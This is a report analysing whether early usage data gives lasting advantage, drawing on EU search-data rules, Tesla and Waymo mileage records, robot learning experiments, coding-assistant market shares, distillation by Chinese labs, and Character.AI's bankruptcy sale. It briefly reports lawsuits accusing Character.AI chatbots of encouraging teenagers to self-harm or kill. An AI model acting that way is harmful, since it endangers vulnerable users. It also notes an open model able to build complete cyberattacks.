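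Google challenged the order in court at the end of September, warning of irreversible harm, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). It also asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime and cited risks to privacy, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, complains that companies licensing the data must pass external audits, but nobody outside Google will check Google's figures for costs and filtering, according to Rijo's *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (2026).

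Licensing under the new rules is due to begin in January 2027, so they can't yet have had any effect on search quality or market share. If the order survives, it will make a good natural experiment, because several small search engines will gain a lot of data at a known date. The Cliqz results predict better answers to rare queries. The results from Allcott and colleagues predict that few people will switch unless something also persuades them to try the improved product. (In theory, the promise of shared data could also make rivals less eager to win users of their own.)

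### From search to AI agents

Much of the work people give AI agents resembles rare queries more than popular ones. A request to reconcile two badly kept spreadsheets under one company's accounting rules may never recur in the same form. If agents needed examples of each such task, the firm with the most users would have a larger advantage than Google has in search.

But Cliqz relied heavily on how often people had clicked each result for the same or similar queries. A language model can often answer a question that nobody has asked before, because it has learned from a large body of text. Usage data on unusual tasks therefore probably matter most where the necessary knowledge was never published. Feedback on an agent's work is also slower and less clear than a click.

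Customers may also respond more strongly to the quality of agents than to the quality of Bing. Search is free, and a poor result usually wastes a few seconds. A company that pays for agents has good reason to test several and switch to one that makes fewer mistakes. Assistants preinstalled on a phone or in office software are closer to search, and many people may never look for an alternative.

An early agent could also keep its customers because they have never tried another, even if its usage data gave it no advantage. A rival would then do better to pay for trials than to collect more data. In the search experiment, modest payments and two weeks of use moved about a fifth of Google users' searches to Bing.

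## Driving and robot fleets: what the mileage records show

A search engine can test a new version on the public at little risk, but a robotaxi company needs a lot of evidence before it removes the human driver. Tesla and Waymo have gathered that evidence in almost opposite ways, and comparing them is the closest thing to a test of whether the firm with the most usage data wins.

Tesla sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It is a Level 2 system, which means the car steers and brakes but the owner must watch the road and take over when necessary. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, runs Level 4 robotaxis, which need no human driver within their service area. Waymo reports rider-only miles, meaning miles with no driver or safety monitor aboard.

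The fleets differ in size and sensors. Tesla puts its American fleet at over three million cars, which together drive more than 30 billion miles a year. In *Tesla FSD 'subscriptions' hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk's pay package wants*, Lambert (2026) reports 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions worldwide in October 2026, including people who bought the software outright. Waymo has only about 3,000 cars, but each carries lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras.

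### How a drive becomes a training example

If FSD doesn't slow down for a mattress in the road and the owner brakes, the takeover marks a likely mistake, much as a programmer's correction does. The owner's driving after the takeover shows one way to handle the problem. But people also take over because they're nervous or want to stop for coffee, so Tesla has to work out which takeovers matter.

Tesla can also learn from drivers who never turn FSD on. In shadow testing, a new version of the software plans in the background without controlling the car, and Tesla looks for moments when the plan differs from what the driver did. Triggers like the 221 that Karpathy described can then pick out scenes worth keeping. Shadow testing is safe, but it can't show what would have happened if the software had acted on its plan.

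A robotaxi has nobody aboard to take over, so Waymo has to find mistakes in other ways. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a second AI system, the Critic, that looks for bad driving, from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking, in both road and simulated miles. Riders and local residents also send complaints. Waymo labels the relevant recordings automatically, retrains its models, tests them in simulation and puts them through a safety review.

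Simulation also lets Waymo practise handling events that its cars have hardly ever encountered. In Waymo's "closed-loop" simulations, the other cars react to what the robotaxi does, which they can't do when a simulator only replays a recording. For example, if the robotaxi swerves to avoid a car cutting across three lanes, the driver behind may brake, and the robotaxi then has to respond to that.

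Tesla's scale matters most for very rare events. At 40 million FSD miles a day, its customers encounter a once-in-100-million-miles event nearly three times a week, while Waymo's cars encounter one about twice a year. For a once-in-a-million-miles event, the weekly figures are about 280 for Tesla and four for Waymo, and four a week may well be enough to learn from.

Tesla probably doesn't train on most of its miles. In July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that FSD had driven 12 billion miles and that the training data contained more than 1,000 lifetimes of driving, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*. CleanTechnica reports that Waymo equates its roughly 270 million miles with more than 300 lifetimes, or about 900,000 miles per lifetime. If Tesla's lifetimes are about as long, 1,000 of them equal 0.9 billion miles, or 7.5% of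 its FSD total. Waymo presumably trains on a selection too, so total mileage is a poor guide to how much informative data either company has.

### The two records

Tesla's FSD passed 14 billion supervised miles on 27 August 2026, 24 days after passing 13 billion, according to *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, a blog post by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories. That works out to about 42 million miles a day. The pace was 14 million a day at the start of the year and 29 million by late April, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). If the August pace continued, the total reached about 18 billion at the start of December.

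Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). It averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter. At that pace, it would have reached about 304 million in late August. By that estimate, Tesla had about 46 supervised miles for every rider-only mile of Waymo's.

Only some of Tesla's miles resemble taxi driving. Nearly 3.8 billion of the first 10.1 billion were on city streets, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026). If that share still held in August, Tesla had about 17 supervised city miles for every rider-only mile Waymo had.

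Waymo is far ahead of Tesla in unsupervised miles. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat of each car, and took more than a year to reach 380,000 unsupervised miles, a total Compton (2026) reported in July in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Six weeks later, Dow (2026) covered the next milestone in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. Waymo then had about 300 times as many driverless miles as Tesla. The figure for the end of September comes from a Tencent News article on Tesla's quarterly results, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

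| Date in 2026 | Tesla's unsupervised total | Average per week since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 miles | n/a |
| 3 September | 1 million | 101,000 |
| 30 September | About 2 million | About 260,000 |
| 2 December | 10 million, possibly including supervised miles | About 890,000, if all were unsupervised |

Tesla did not explain what it had counted in its December figure of 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised rides or earlier road tests. Tesla's best week by mid-October was 558,000 unsupervised miles. Weekly mileage would have had to keep growing by about 17% a week for unsupervised miles alone to reach 10 million. Growth of 10% a week would have produced about 8.5 million.

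Growth of 17% is possible, since Tesla's weekly mileage had been doubling about every four weeks. It would imply about 1.5 million miles a week by the start of December. Tesla had just over 1,300 robotaxis by then, so each would have had to average more than 1,100 miles a week, slightly less than Waymo's cars do. The claim is therefore possible, but it can't yet count as a record of driverless miles. Even if it is correct, Waymo has roughly 36 times as many driverless miles.

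### Did the bigger dataset help?

The company with the largest dataset did not launch the first driverless service. Waymo had driven only about 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with safety drivers, when it began counting rider-only miles in 2020. Tesla's customers now cover that distance with FSD in about half a day. Waymo used simulation to make up part of the difference. Its *Where the next 10 million miles will take us* (2018) describes 7 billion simulated miles alongside the company's first 10 million real ones.

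In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said safe unsupervised driving would require 10 billion miles of driving data, after earlier suggesting six billion, Electrek reports. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system passed 10 billion miles in May, but customers using it still have to watch the road. In October, Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

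A company can remove the driver once failures are rare enough. How many miles that takes depends on the sensors, the model, the roads and the company's tolerance for risk, so a round number chosen in advance is mostly a guess. The scaling experiments give no evidence that driving software becomes safe at a particular mileage.

Tesla's rapid growth since July is the best evidence that its data may be starting to help, though late. Kothari compares Waymo's first 10 million miles on public roads, which took ten years, with Tesla's, which Tesla claims took about a year and a half. But Waymo's early miles were tests with people in the driver's seat. Waymo's safety reports show that it reached 10 million rider-only miles around the start of 2024, more than three years after it opened its driverless service to the public. Tesla was still much faster if most of its 10 million miles were driverless.

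However, a latecomer may be faster for reasons unrelated to its fleet data. Tesla could use AI methods and chips that didn't exist in 2020, and passengers and officials were already used to Waymo's driverless cars. Mileage also grows when a company adds cars, even if the software stays the same. Tesla began offering rides in the Cybercab, a purpose-built two-seater, on the day it announced a million unsupervised miles.

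The exponent measured in Cruise's scaling experiment suggests that 46 times as much data alone would lower prediction loss by about a third, or by less if the error cannot fall below some minimum. Even if collisions fell by more, a rival's better sensors or model could cancel out the lead.

### Waymo's "false summit"

In an August post, Waymo calls turning a driver-assistance system into a fully autonomous one a "false summit" and insists on a purpose-built system that has driven with no human in the car. The post doesn't name Tesla, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads it as a direct attack on Tesla's strategy.

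Part of the argument is that supervision hides how the software would have behaved on its own. When an owner brakes for the mattress, Tesla never finds out whether FSD would have stopped a moment later. A cautious owner may also take over long before anything goes wrong, or avoid using FSD on difficult roads. The recordings then contain many near-mistakes but few cases in which the software had to recover without help. A similar lack of such cases caused NVIDIA's simulated cars to drift off the road.

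Supervision also complicates the safety figures. Tesla claims that cars using FSD have seven times fewer collisions than the American average, while Elluswamy compared FSD with manual driving and reported twice the distance between collisions. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid. But both figures measure a person and the software driving together, and people may choose FSD for easier trips, so neither figure shows how often the software would crash alone.

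Tesla had made the opposite case a month before Waymo's post. Elluswamy argues that a huge fleet encounters the strange situations a driverless car must handle, and that Tesla can extract them and train on them. A model that sees enough takeovers may learn to avoid the situations that led to them. Waymo's history partly supports this, because its engineers also learned from millions of miles with safety drivers before removing any of those drivers.

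Waymo says that a driver-assistance system can't safely become a driverless one. Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis show that such a system can become driverless, but their record is too short to show whether it can do so safely. If no serious crash happens in 380,000 miles, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 127,000 miles (the mileage divided by three) at 95% confidence. Dow also disputes Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents", because government documents had listed at least 17 robotaxi incidents by May.

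Waymo has a longer record and reports better results. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers well over 100 million driverless miles and reports that its cars have fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That is strong evidence that Waymo's approach works. It doesn't show that another approach would fail, or that the driverless miles made the cars safe, since Waymo had to trust the cars before it could run them without drivers.

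Waymo also has a commercial motive. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends to regulators would favor the company because of its head start. If regulators required millions of driverless miles before allowing a large service, Waymo's experience would protect it even from a rival with equally good software.

### One week in Austin

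In October, Musk said Tesla's race with Waymo "was never a real contest". He was responding to a chart from Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that collects figures from both companies. It showed Tesla driving 438,000 miles in Austin without a safety monitor in the week ending 18 October, compared with 406,000 for Waymo.

The two figures cover different periods. Tesla publishes its mileage weekly, so the chart used its latest week, which also had the highest mileage. Waymo publishes about three months after each quarter ends, so the chart used its weekly average for April to June. Waymo would have matched Tesla in October if its Austin mileage had grown by 8% since the spring, but the chart can't show whether it grew that much.

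The order in Austin may not matter for long, because Tesla was growing quickly there. Its mileage had risen 30% in a single week, more than enough to close a gap of that size. But Austin is by far Tesla's strongest city. Across the country, Waymo's spring average was seven times Tesla's best week, and Lambert notes that Waymo drove more in each of Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles than Tesla did everywhere combined.

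Even a fair comparison of mileage would measure the size of each service, not the quality of its driving, because a company can double its mileage by running twice as many cars. Comparing the quality of the companies' software would require counts of crashes, traffic violations and requests for remote help per mile on similar roads.

### What else differs between them

Sensors are the most obvious complication. Waymo found that its models' perception was much better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. Detailed maps also help, because they supply the lane positions and leave the car's software more capacity to track cyclists or roadworks. Waymo may therefore need far less data to reach the same level of safety, which would explain its early start even if driverless miles have no special value.

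The software differs too. FSD is an end-to-end system, in which a single neural network turns camera images into driving commands. Waymo uses a few large models plus a separate safety layer that checks every planned movement against physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems couldn't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. The safety layer can prevent crashes that the large models haven't learned to avoid, so it partly substitutes for training data.

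Both companies also use remote staff, and mileage figures don't show how much. In January 2026, Tesla moved its human monitors from the front seat to a car following behind, and it now allows occasional remote control. A mile in which a remote operator steers the car out of a blocked junction is weaker evidence of the software's ability than one the car drives unaided. Mileage also depends on caution. If two companies have equally good systems, the one willing to accept more risk will remove its drivers sooner and report more driverless miles.

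Most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than other states do. The looser rules help Tesla expand, but future growth may depend on regulators. The federal road-safety agency has sent Tesla 21 requests about how the company certified that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, meets safety standards.

Tesla's biggest advantage over Waymo may turn out to be its factories rather than its data. According to 苏, Tesla's Texas plant can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, about 40 times the number of cars in Waymo's fleet. Tesla also spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, and $4.7 billion on capital investment, more than double the year-earlier amount. If Tesla overtakes Waymo, it will be hard to tell how much usage data contributed.

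Tesla could test how much the size of its customer fleet matters by training the same model on 2%, 10%, 50% and 100% of its recordings, then counting failures on a fixed set of difficult drives. The 2% model would be trained on about as many miles as Waymo's fleet has driven. If it failed barely more often than the model trained on all the recordings, fleet size would have little to do with Tesla's progress.

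### Firms with smaller fleets

Wayve, a British company that supplies carmakers, has built competitive driving software without a fleet of millions of cars, which suggests that fleet data is not decisive. Like Tesla, it uses an end-to-end system. In 2025 it said it had adapted a system trained mainly in Britain to American roads with about 500 hours of local driving, collected over eight weeks. Nissan chose its software for driver-assistance systems due from the 2027 financial year. Drivers will still have to supervise these cars, so the deal shows that a small fleet can be enough for a commercial Level 2 product, but does not show that it can be enough for a driverless one.

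Carmakers can also start from NVIDIA's software. In January 2026 the chipmaker released Alpamayo, an open driving model, along with more than 1,700 hours of recordings from 25 countries. Mercedes-Benz uses NVIDIA's driving software in its CLA saloon. A carmaker that buys a system no longer needs its own data flywheel to offer driver assistance. The supplier may gain one, though, because it can learn from several carmakers' fleets if their contracts allow it.

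China provides a better test of driverless operation. The search company Baidu reported in November 2025 that its Apollo Go robotaxis had completed 250,000 fully driverless rides in a week, about as many as Waymo had been providing the previous spring. Apollo Go had roughly a thousand cars. It had neither Tesla's customers nor Waymo's recordings, so at least one rival could gather the data it needed independently. Like Waymo, though, it had a wealthy parent company, years of development and cars fitted with lidar.

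These firms make a data monopoly in driving look unlikely, but experience may still be valuable. Baidu and Waymo mostly serve different countries, so they rarely compete for the same passengers. A rival may also catch up on ordinary driving but remain behind on the rarest accidents, which can take hundreds of millions of miles to measure.

### Robots that improve at work

Outside driving, robots have only recently begun to work long enough to learn from their own deployment. Experiments on this are small, but they isolate the effect of experience much better than the fleet records do, because researchers can compare the same model before and after training on data from that work.

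*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025) describes how Stanford researchers placed a robot called Scanford in the university's East Asia Library for two weeks. The robot drove along the aisles photographing shelves, and a model that handles both images and text identified the books. This was difficult because many labels are worn or partly hidden, and titles appear in several languages. The library's catalogue lists where each book belongs, so the system could correct misread titles without anyone labelling the photographs.

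After training on images of 2,103 shelves, the model identified 71.8% of books correctly, up from 32.0%. It also became better at reading difficult text unrelated to libraries.

| Test | Before deployment data | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying books on the shelves | 32.0% | 71.8% |
| Reading difficult English text | 24.8% | 46.6% |
| Reading difficult Chinese text | 30.8% | 38.0% |

The last two rows are relevant to self-acceleration, because data from one task helped with another, at least when both involved reading. The robot did not get better at picking up books or opening doors, so the experiment gives no reason to expect library data to automate the rest of a librarian's job.

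The library deployment doesn't suggest much of a first-mover advantage either. The researchers estimate that the robot saved 18.7 hours of human work, so a person with a camera could probably have photographed the same shelves in about half a working week. The catalogue was the scarcer resource, and the library could give any other developer access to it.

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, tested learning on object-handling tasks. *π\*0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) describes a model that controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions. The model first learns from demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task by itself, and when it makes a serious mistake, a person takes control and shows it how to recover.

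A second model estimates how close the robot is to finishing at each point in these attempts. Actions that bring the robot closer than expected are labeled good in the training data, and those that set it back are labeled bad. The robot's model learns from both kinds of example, and the developers then instruct it to choose good actions. This lets it learn from failed attempts, whereas simple imitation would copy the mistakes.

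The team tried the method on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the robot completed more than twice as many jobs per hour after learning from experience, and it failed roughly half as often. Speed matters commercially because a laundry has little use for a robot that takes ten minutes to fold a shirt, even if it folds it perfectly.

The method addresses Waymo's complaint about supervised data because the robot can make mistakes before anyone intervenes. Dropping a shirt does little harm, but developers can't let a car hit things so that it learns. Robot developers can therefore collect informative failures quickly in their own workshops, as Physical Intelligence did with much of its practice. Deploying robots to customers would become more valuable if the remaining failures came mainly from conditions developers couldn't reproduce in a workshop,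 such as thousands of differently cluttered homes.

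## Market history: whether early leaders kept their lead

Hardly any company has sold learning robots for long enough to show whether an early lead lasts. Coding assistants have been sold for longer. Since 2022, a start-up has taken market share from the first mover, and two AI laboratories have gone on to take most of the market.

### From Copilot to Claude Code and Codex

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, put its coding assistant Copilot on general sale in June 2022. Okta, a maker of log-in software, calls Copilot the first mainstream success of generative AI in business and attributes its early lead to being first. In 2025 the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures wrote that its rival Cursor had captured a significant share of the market even though Copilot "had every structural advantage".

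Anysphere, the start-up that makes Cursor, soon faced much larger competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI supply models to other coding tools and also sell their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. According to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, Claude Code was earning about $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, over $6 billion by the end of March and over $14 billion by June.

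Growth slowed in July. In the four weeks to 10 August, Claude Code grew by 5.2%, which would still almost double its size in a year, while Codex grew by 20.8%. Codex passed 20 million weekly users later in August. Some of those users probably aren't programmers, since OpenAI's July milestones combined Codex with its agent for office work.

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on what businesses pay for AI, has the best recent spending figures. The 2025 figure for other products in this table is calculated from their 2.9-fold growth.

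| Coding products | Spending in 2025 | Spending in 2026 | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | About $1 billion | $24.0 billion | 22% | 70% |
| All others | About $3.5 billion | $10.1 billion | 78% | 30% |

Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in this account, but the change is too large to be explained by presentation alone.

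The other products lost more than half of their market share while almost tripling their sales. This could have happened without any customers leaving Cursor. The whole market in 2025 was worth only about 13% of the 2026 total, so most of the 2026 spending came from new customers or from existing ones who spent far more. In a market growing this fast, an early leader can keep all its customers and still end up with a small share.

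Copilot's current position is harder to establish. Menlo Ventures attributes 96% of coding spending to companies founded around AI. If it counts Copilot among the older firms' products, as its 2025 report did, Copilot earns at most about $1.4 billion a year from businesses. But a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, an undated survey by another venture-capital firm, found that Copilot was still the leading coding tool in large enterprises. The surveys may date from different months. They may also measure different things, because a company can give all its programmers Copilot for a modest monthly fee and spend far more on a few teams whose agents run all day.

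Anthropic seems to be well ahead of OpenAI in coding revenue. Rojas (2026) reports this in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* but doesn't give each company's share. Even if Claude Code's sales had not grown since June, they would make up about 58% of the two products' combined $24 billion, though the June figure and the combined total come from different sources and may not cover the same customers.

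### What decided each change

According to Menlo Ventures, Cursor gained on Copilot mainly through product design. Cursor was quicker than Copilot to let its assistant draw on a whole codebase instead of the open file, and edit several files at once. A competitor could think of either feature without millions of logged suggestions, and anyone who uses the product can see how they work.

GitHub hardly used data from Copilot's users for training before April 2026, so Copilot's loss of share shows that having a lot of users doesn't protect a firm that learns little from them. We can't tell from this case whether a working data flywheel would have protected Copilot.

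The rise of Claude Code has more to do with the underlying model. Menlo Ventures dates agents' ability to carry out long tasks with little supervision to Anthropic's release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Agent traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, tripled within a week of the release. Anthropic did not retrain Opus 4.5 during that week, so the jump must reflect what the model could already do at release.

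Usage data may still have helped make Opus 4.5 good. Anthropic had begun asking individual users for permission to train on their coding sessions about three months earlier, but it has not published a figure for how much those sessions contributed. Cursor also had plenty of logs and trained its own Composer models partly on live use, but it built them on a downloaded Chinese model. Its data loop was better documented than Anthropic's, but it started from a weaker model and lost market share.

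Codex's growth in the summer of 2026 looks like a result of distribution. OpenAI folded Codex into ChatGPT, so people who already used the chatbot could start using the agent without looking for a new product. 虎嗅网 adds a simpler reason for Claude Code's slowdown, which is that Anthropic had already won over most of the developers who were easy to convert. OpenAI's early lead in chatbots helped by giving Codex an audience, but a company with an equally popular product and no usage logs could have done the same.

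### Catching up without the leader's logs

A general model can replace a good deal of specialised data if it is strong enough to look things up and test its own work. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes the experience of C3 AI, an American software company whose in-house system for structuring code doesn't appear in public training data. Models that could only retrieve documents about the system passed 11% of the company's internal coding tests. With agents and tools, leading models reached about 60%, though each answer took roughly two minutes. C3 AI then trained its own model for such work, and has repeated the process over five generations as better open models appeared.

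A follower can also start from an open-weight model, which anyone may download and modify. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, took Alibaba's Qwen model and trained it further on 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other text. Computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000, about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on the whole two-year effort.

Most of the rest went on people and infrastructure. About 30 scientists and engineers did the core work, and the company could draw on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts and decades of carefully organised content. Paid experts can thus do much of what customers' corrections do for a company with a flywheel. A start-up with no archive would struggle to copy Thomson Reuters, but that advantage comes from decades of publishing, not from deploying an AI product early. The model handles only 5 to 10% of the work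 inside the company's legal assistant, mostly reviewing large piles of documents, and commercial models do much of the rest.

岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元*, reports from Menlo Ventures' survey that Chinese models account for 89% of American businesses' spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone accounts for 61%. Open models' share of all use by American businesses rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.70 for closed models.

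Even the figures for paid use leave a lot out. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published an investigation into why American firms adopt these models. They concluded that the models are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems, and warned that the United States could become as dependent on them as it once was on Huawei's telecoms equipment.

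Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what the committees learned from three companies:

| Company | Use of Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| Anysphere | Built Cursor's Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, which became public only after an outside developer identified it |
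| DoorDash | Deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run |

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Airbnb runs its Qwen models in the United States, so Alibaba has no obvious way to use those 80,000 daily exchanges to improve Qwen. Open weights break the flywheel for the firm that built the model, because the firm that deploys it gets the data. They also let a latecomer start with a good product and immediately collect data from its own customers.

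This route could become harder to take. The committees note that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They also recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work. Firms that had to switch to American open models would have weaker options, since the best of them came tenth in the latest ranking the committees examined, behind six Chinese models.

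### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A developer sends questions to the stronger model and keeps the good answers as training examples. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because developers get repeated use out of one expensive query.

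Distillation can weaken the flywheel because it lets rivals copy a model's improvements by training on its answers. If a leader's model has learned to write better code from millions of corrections, a rival can train on that code without seeing the corrections. Hagiu and Wright argue that a data advantage lasts only if rivals can't easily copy the resulting improvement, and a model open to any paying customer often fails to meet that condition.

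In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these firms extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, in breach of the American companies' terms. They call distillation the core of the firms' development strategy.

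Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found a wide range of distillation projects (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, and it isn't in itself illegal.

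The quantities don't settle the argument. Cursor collects billions of tokens for each five-hourly update of its model, so the agencies' total is unremarkable for usage data. But a developer that distils can choose its questions, and all the answers come from a strong model, so each token may be much more useful than one from an ordinary log. Training the same model with and without the distilled examples would test this. Neither side has published such a test, and both have an obvious interest in the answer they give.

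Distillation brings a follower closer to the leader but offers no obvious way to overtake it. Reuters notes that it can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Buying data is another option. Bot Mutiny cites a press report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories. The House committees did not confirm that report.

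A defensible advantage has to last for years, and in at least one field the lead has been shorter. The House committees cite an American developer's finding that the newest open model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier.

### Character.AI's conversations

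Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, even though it owned the kind of asset that a data flywheel is supposed to produce. Its users talked at length with chatbots that played characters, friends and romantic partners, and the company kept the conversations. State attorneys general put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

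In December a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform. Its bid totaled just over $32 million, according to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sale still needed a judge's approval, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

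The price also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models, so the buyer paid at most about $1.50 for each American account. This could suggest that years of intimate conversation with a chatbot are worth almost nothing.

That would be too hasty, because several other things pushed down Character.AI's price. The company had settled lawsuits accusing its chatbots of encouraging teenagers to harm or kill themselves, and it still faced investigations in several jurisdictions. A buyer also has to consider how regulators and parents will react to its plans for the platform.

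The buyer also gets only part of the data, because the sale excludes the accounts of users under 18, which the attorneys general put at 2.1 million. Rijo (2026) points out in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard sale contract included none of the nine conditions state officials proposed for handling user data, so bidders had to guess what the judge might add. Character.AI says that the buyer will keep running the service and that this was not a sale to a data buyer, so perhaps no bidder put a price on the conversations as training material.

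The buyer will also have to share some of the technology with other companies. Google paid $2.7 billion to license it in 2024, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026). If the court approves, Disney will pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims.

The type of data also matters. A conversation with a fictional character has no correct answer and no outcome a company could check, so a model can learn from it how to keep people talking but little about how to do a job. The sale is therefore very weak evidence of what a similar number of coding sessions or insurance claims would be worth. It does show that a large store of conversations won't keep a company in business when its product attracts lawsuits.

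### Where an early user base helped

OpenAI has kept much of the position it gained with ChatGPT. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* reports a survey of about 500 respondents in which 56% of businesses were using OpenAI's models in March 2026 and planned to continue. Claude had risen from 21% to 48% in a year, and the survey firm attributes much of that rise to coding assistants. OpenAI's lead shrank from 41 points to 8, but the company was still first more than three years after launching ChatGPT.

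A large user base does not guarantee that a company will keep its market share, however. Google has an enormous number of users and more than two decades of search logs, but its share of business spending on access to models fell from 21% to 9% in the year to September 2026, according to Menlo Ventures. Over the same period, Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55% and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%.

Anthropic and OpenAI both train on individuals' conversations by default, and OpenAI also offers free use in exchange for data. This is reasonable evidence that the data are worth more to these companies than they cost to collect. But collection costs little for a firm that already runs the product, so the data could be worth collecting without giving the firm a lead that rivals can't close.

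Switching costs may also explain why early customers stay. Rojas argues that once an engineering team has built its reviews, tests and internal tools around one assistant, it would rather renew a contract than retrain everyone. That's plausible, but Copilot and Cursor would have had the same protection, and both still lost share. Rojas also points out that many teams keep a free, downloadable coding agent as a backup.

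IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports a rare estimate of switching time, which DoorDash gave to the House committees. Replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take the company up to six months, but it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. DoorDash was answering politicians who disapproved of these models, so it had reason to understate the difficulty of switching. Six months is still a serious obstacle when the best model changes several times a year, because the old supplier may have caught up by the time a firm finishes moving.

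How much a customer has to rebuild to switch suppliers depends on what it bought. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall 2026), a survey from August 2026, found that 52 of 75 firms using OpenAI's tools for building agents had made them their main platform, compared with 17 of 45 for Anthropic's equivalent. The samples are small, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance alone. Anthropic earns more than OpenAI from selling access to its models, but many of its customers seem to run them inside another company's platform, where the models are easier to replace. OpenAI may therefore be better protected against losing customers than its share of spending suggests.

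Memory could raise switching costs further. After a year at a company, an agent may have accumulated notes on the company's codebase, approval rules and managers' preferences. This within-user learning helps a supplier keep customers but not win new ones, so its value is limited while most spending is new.

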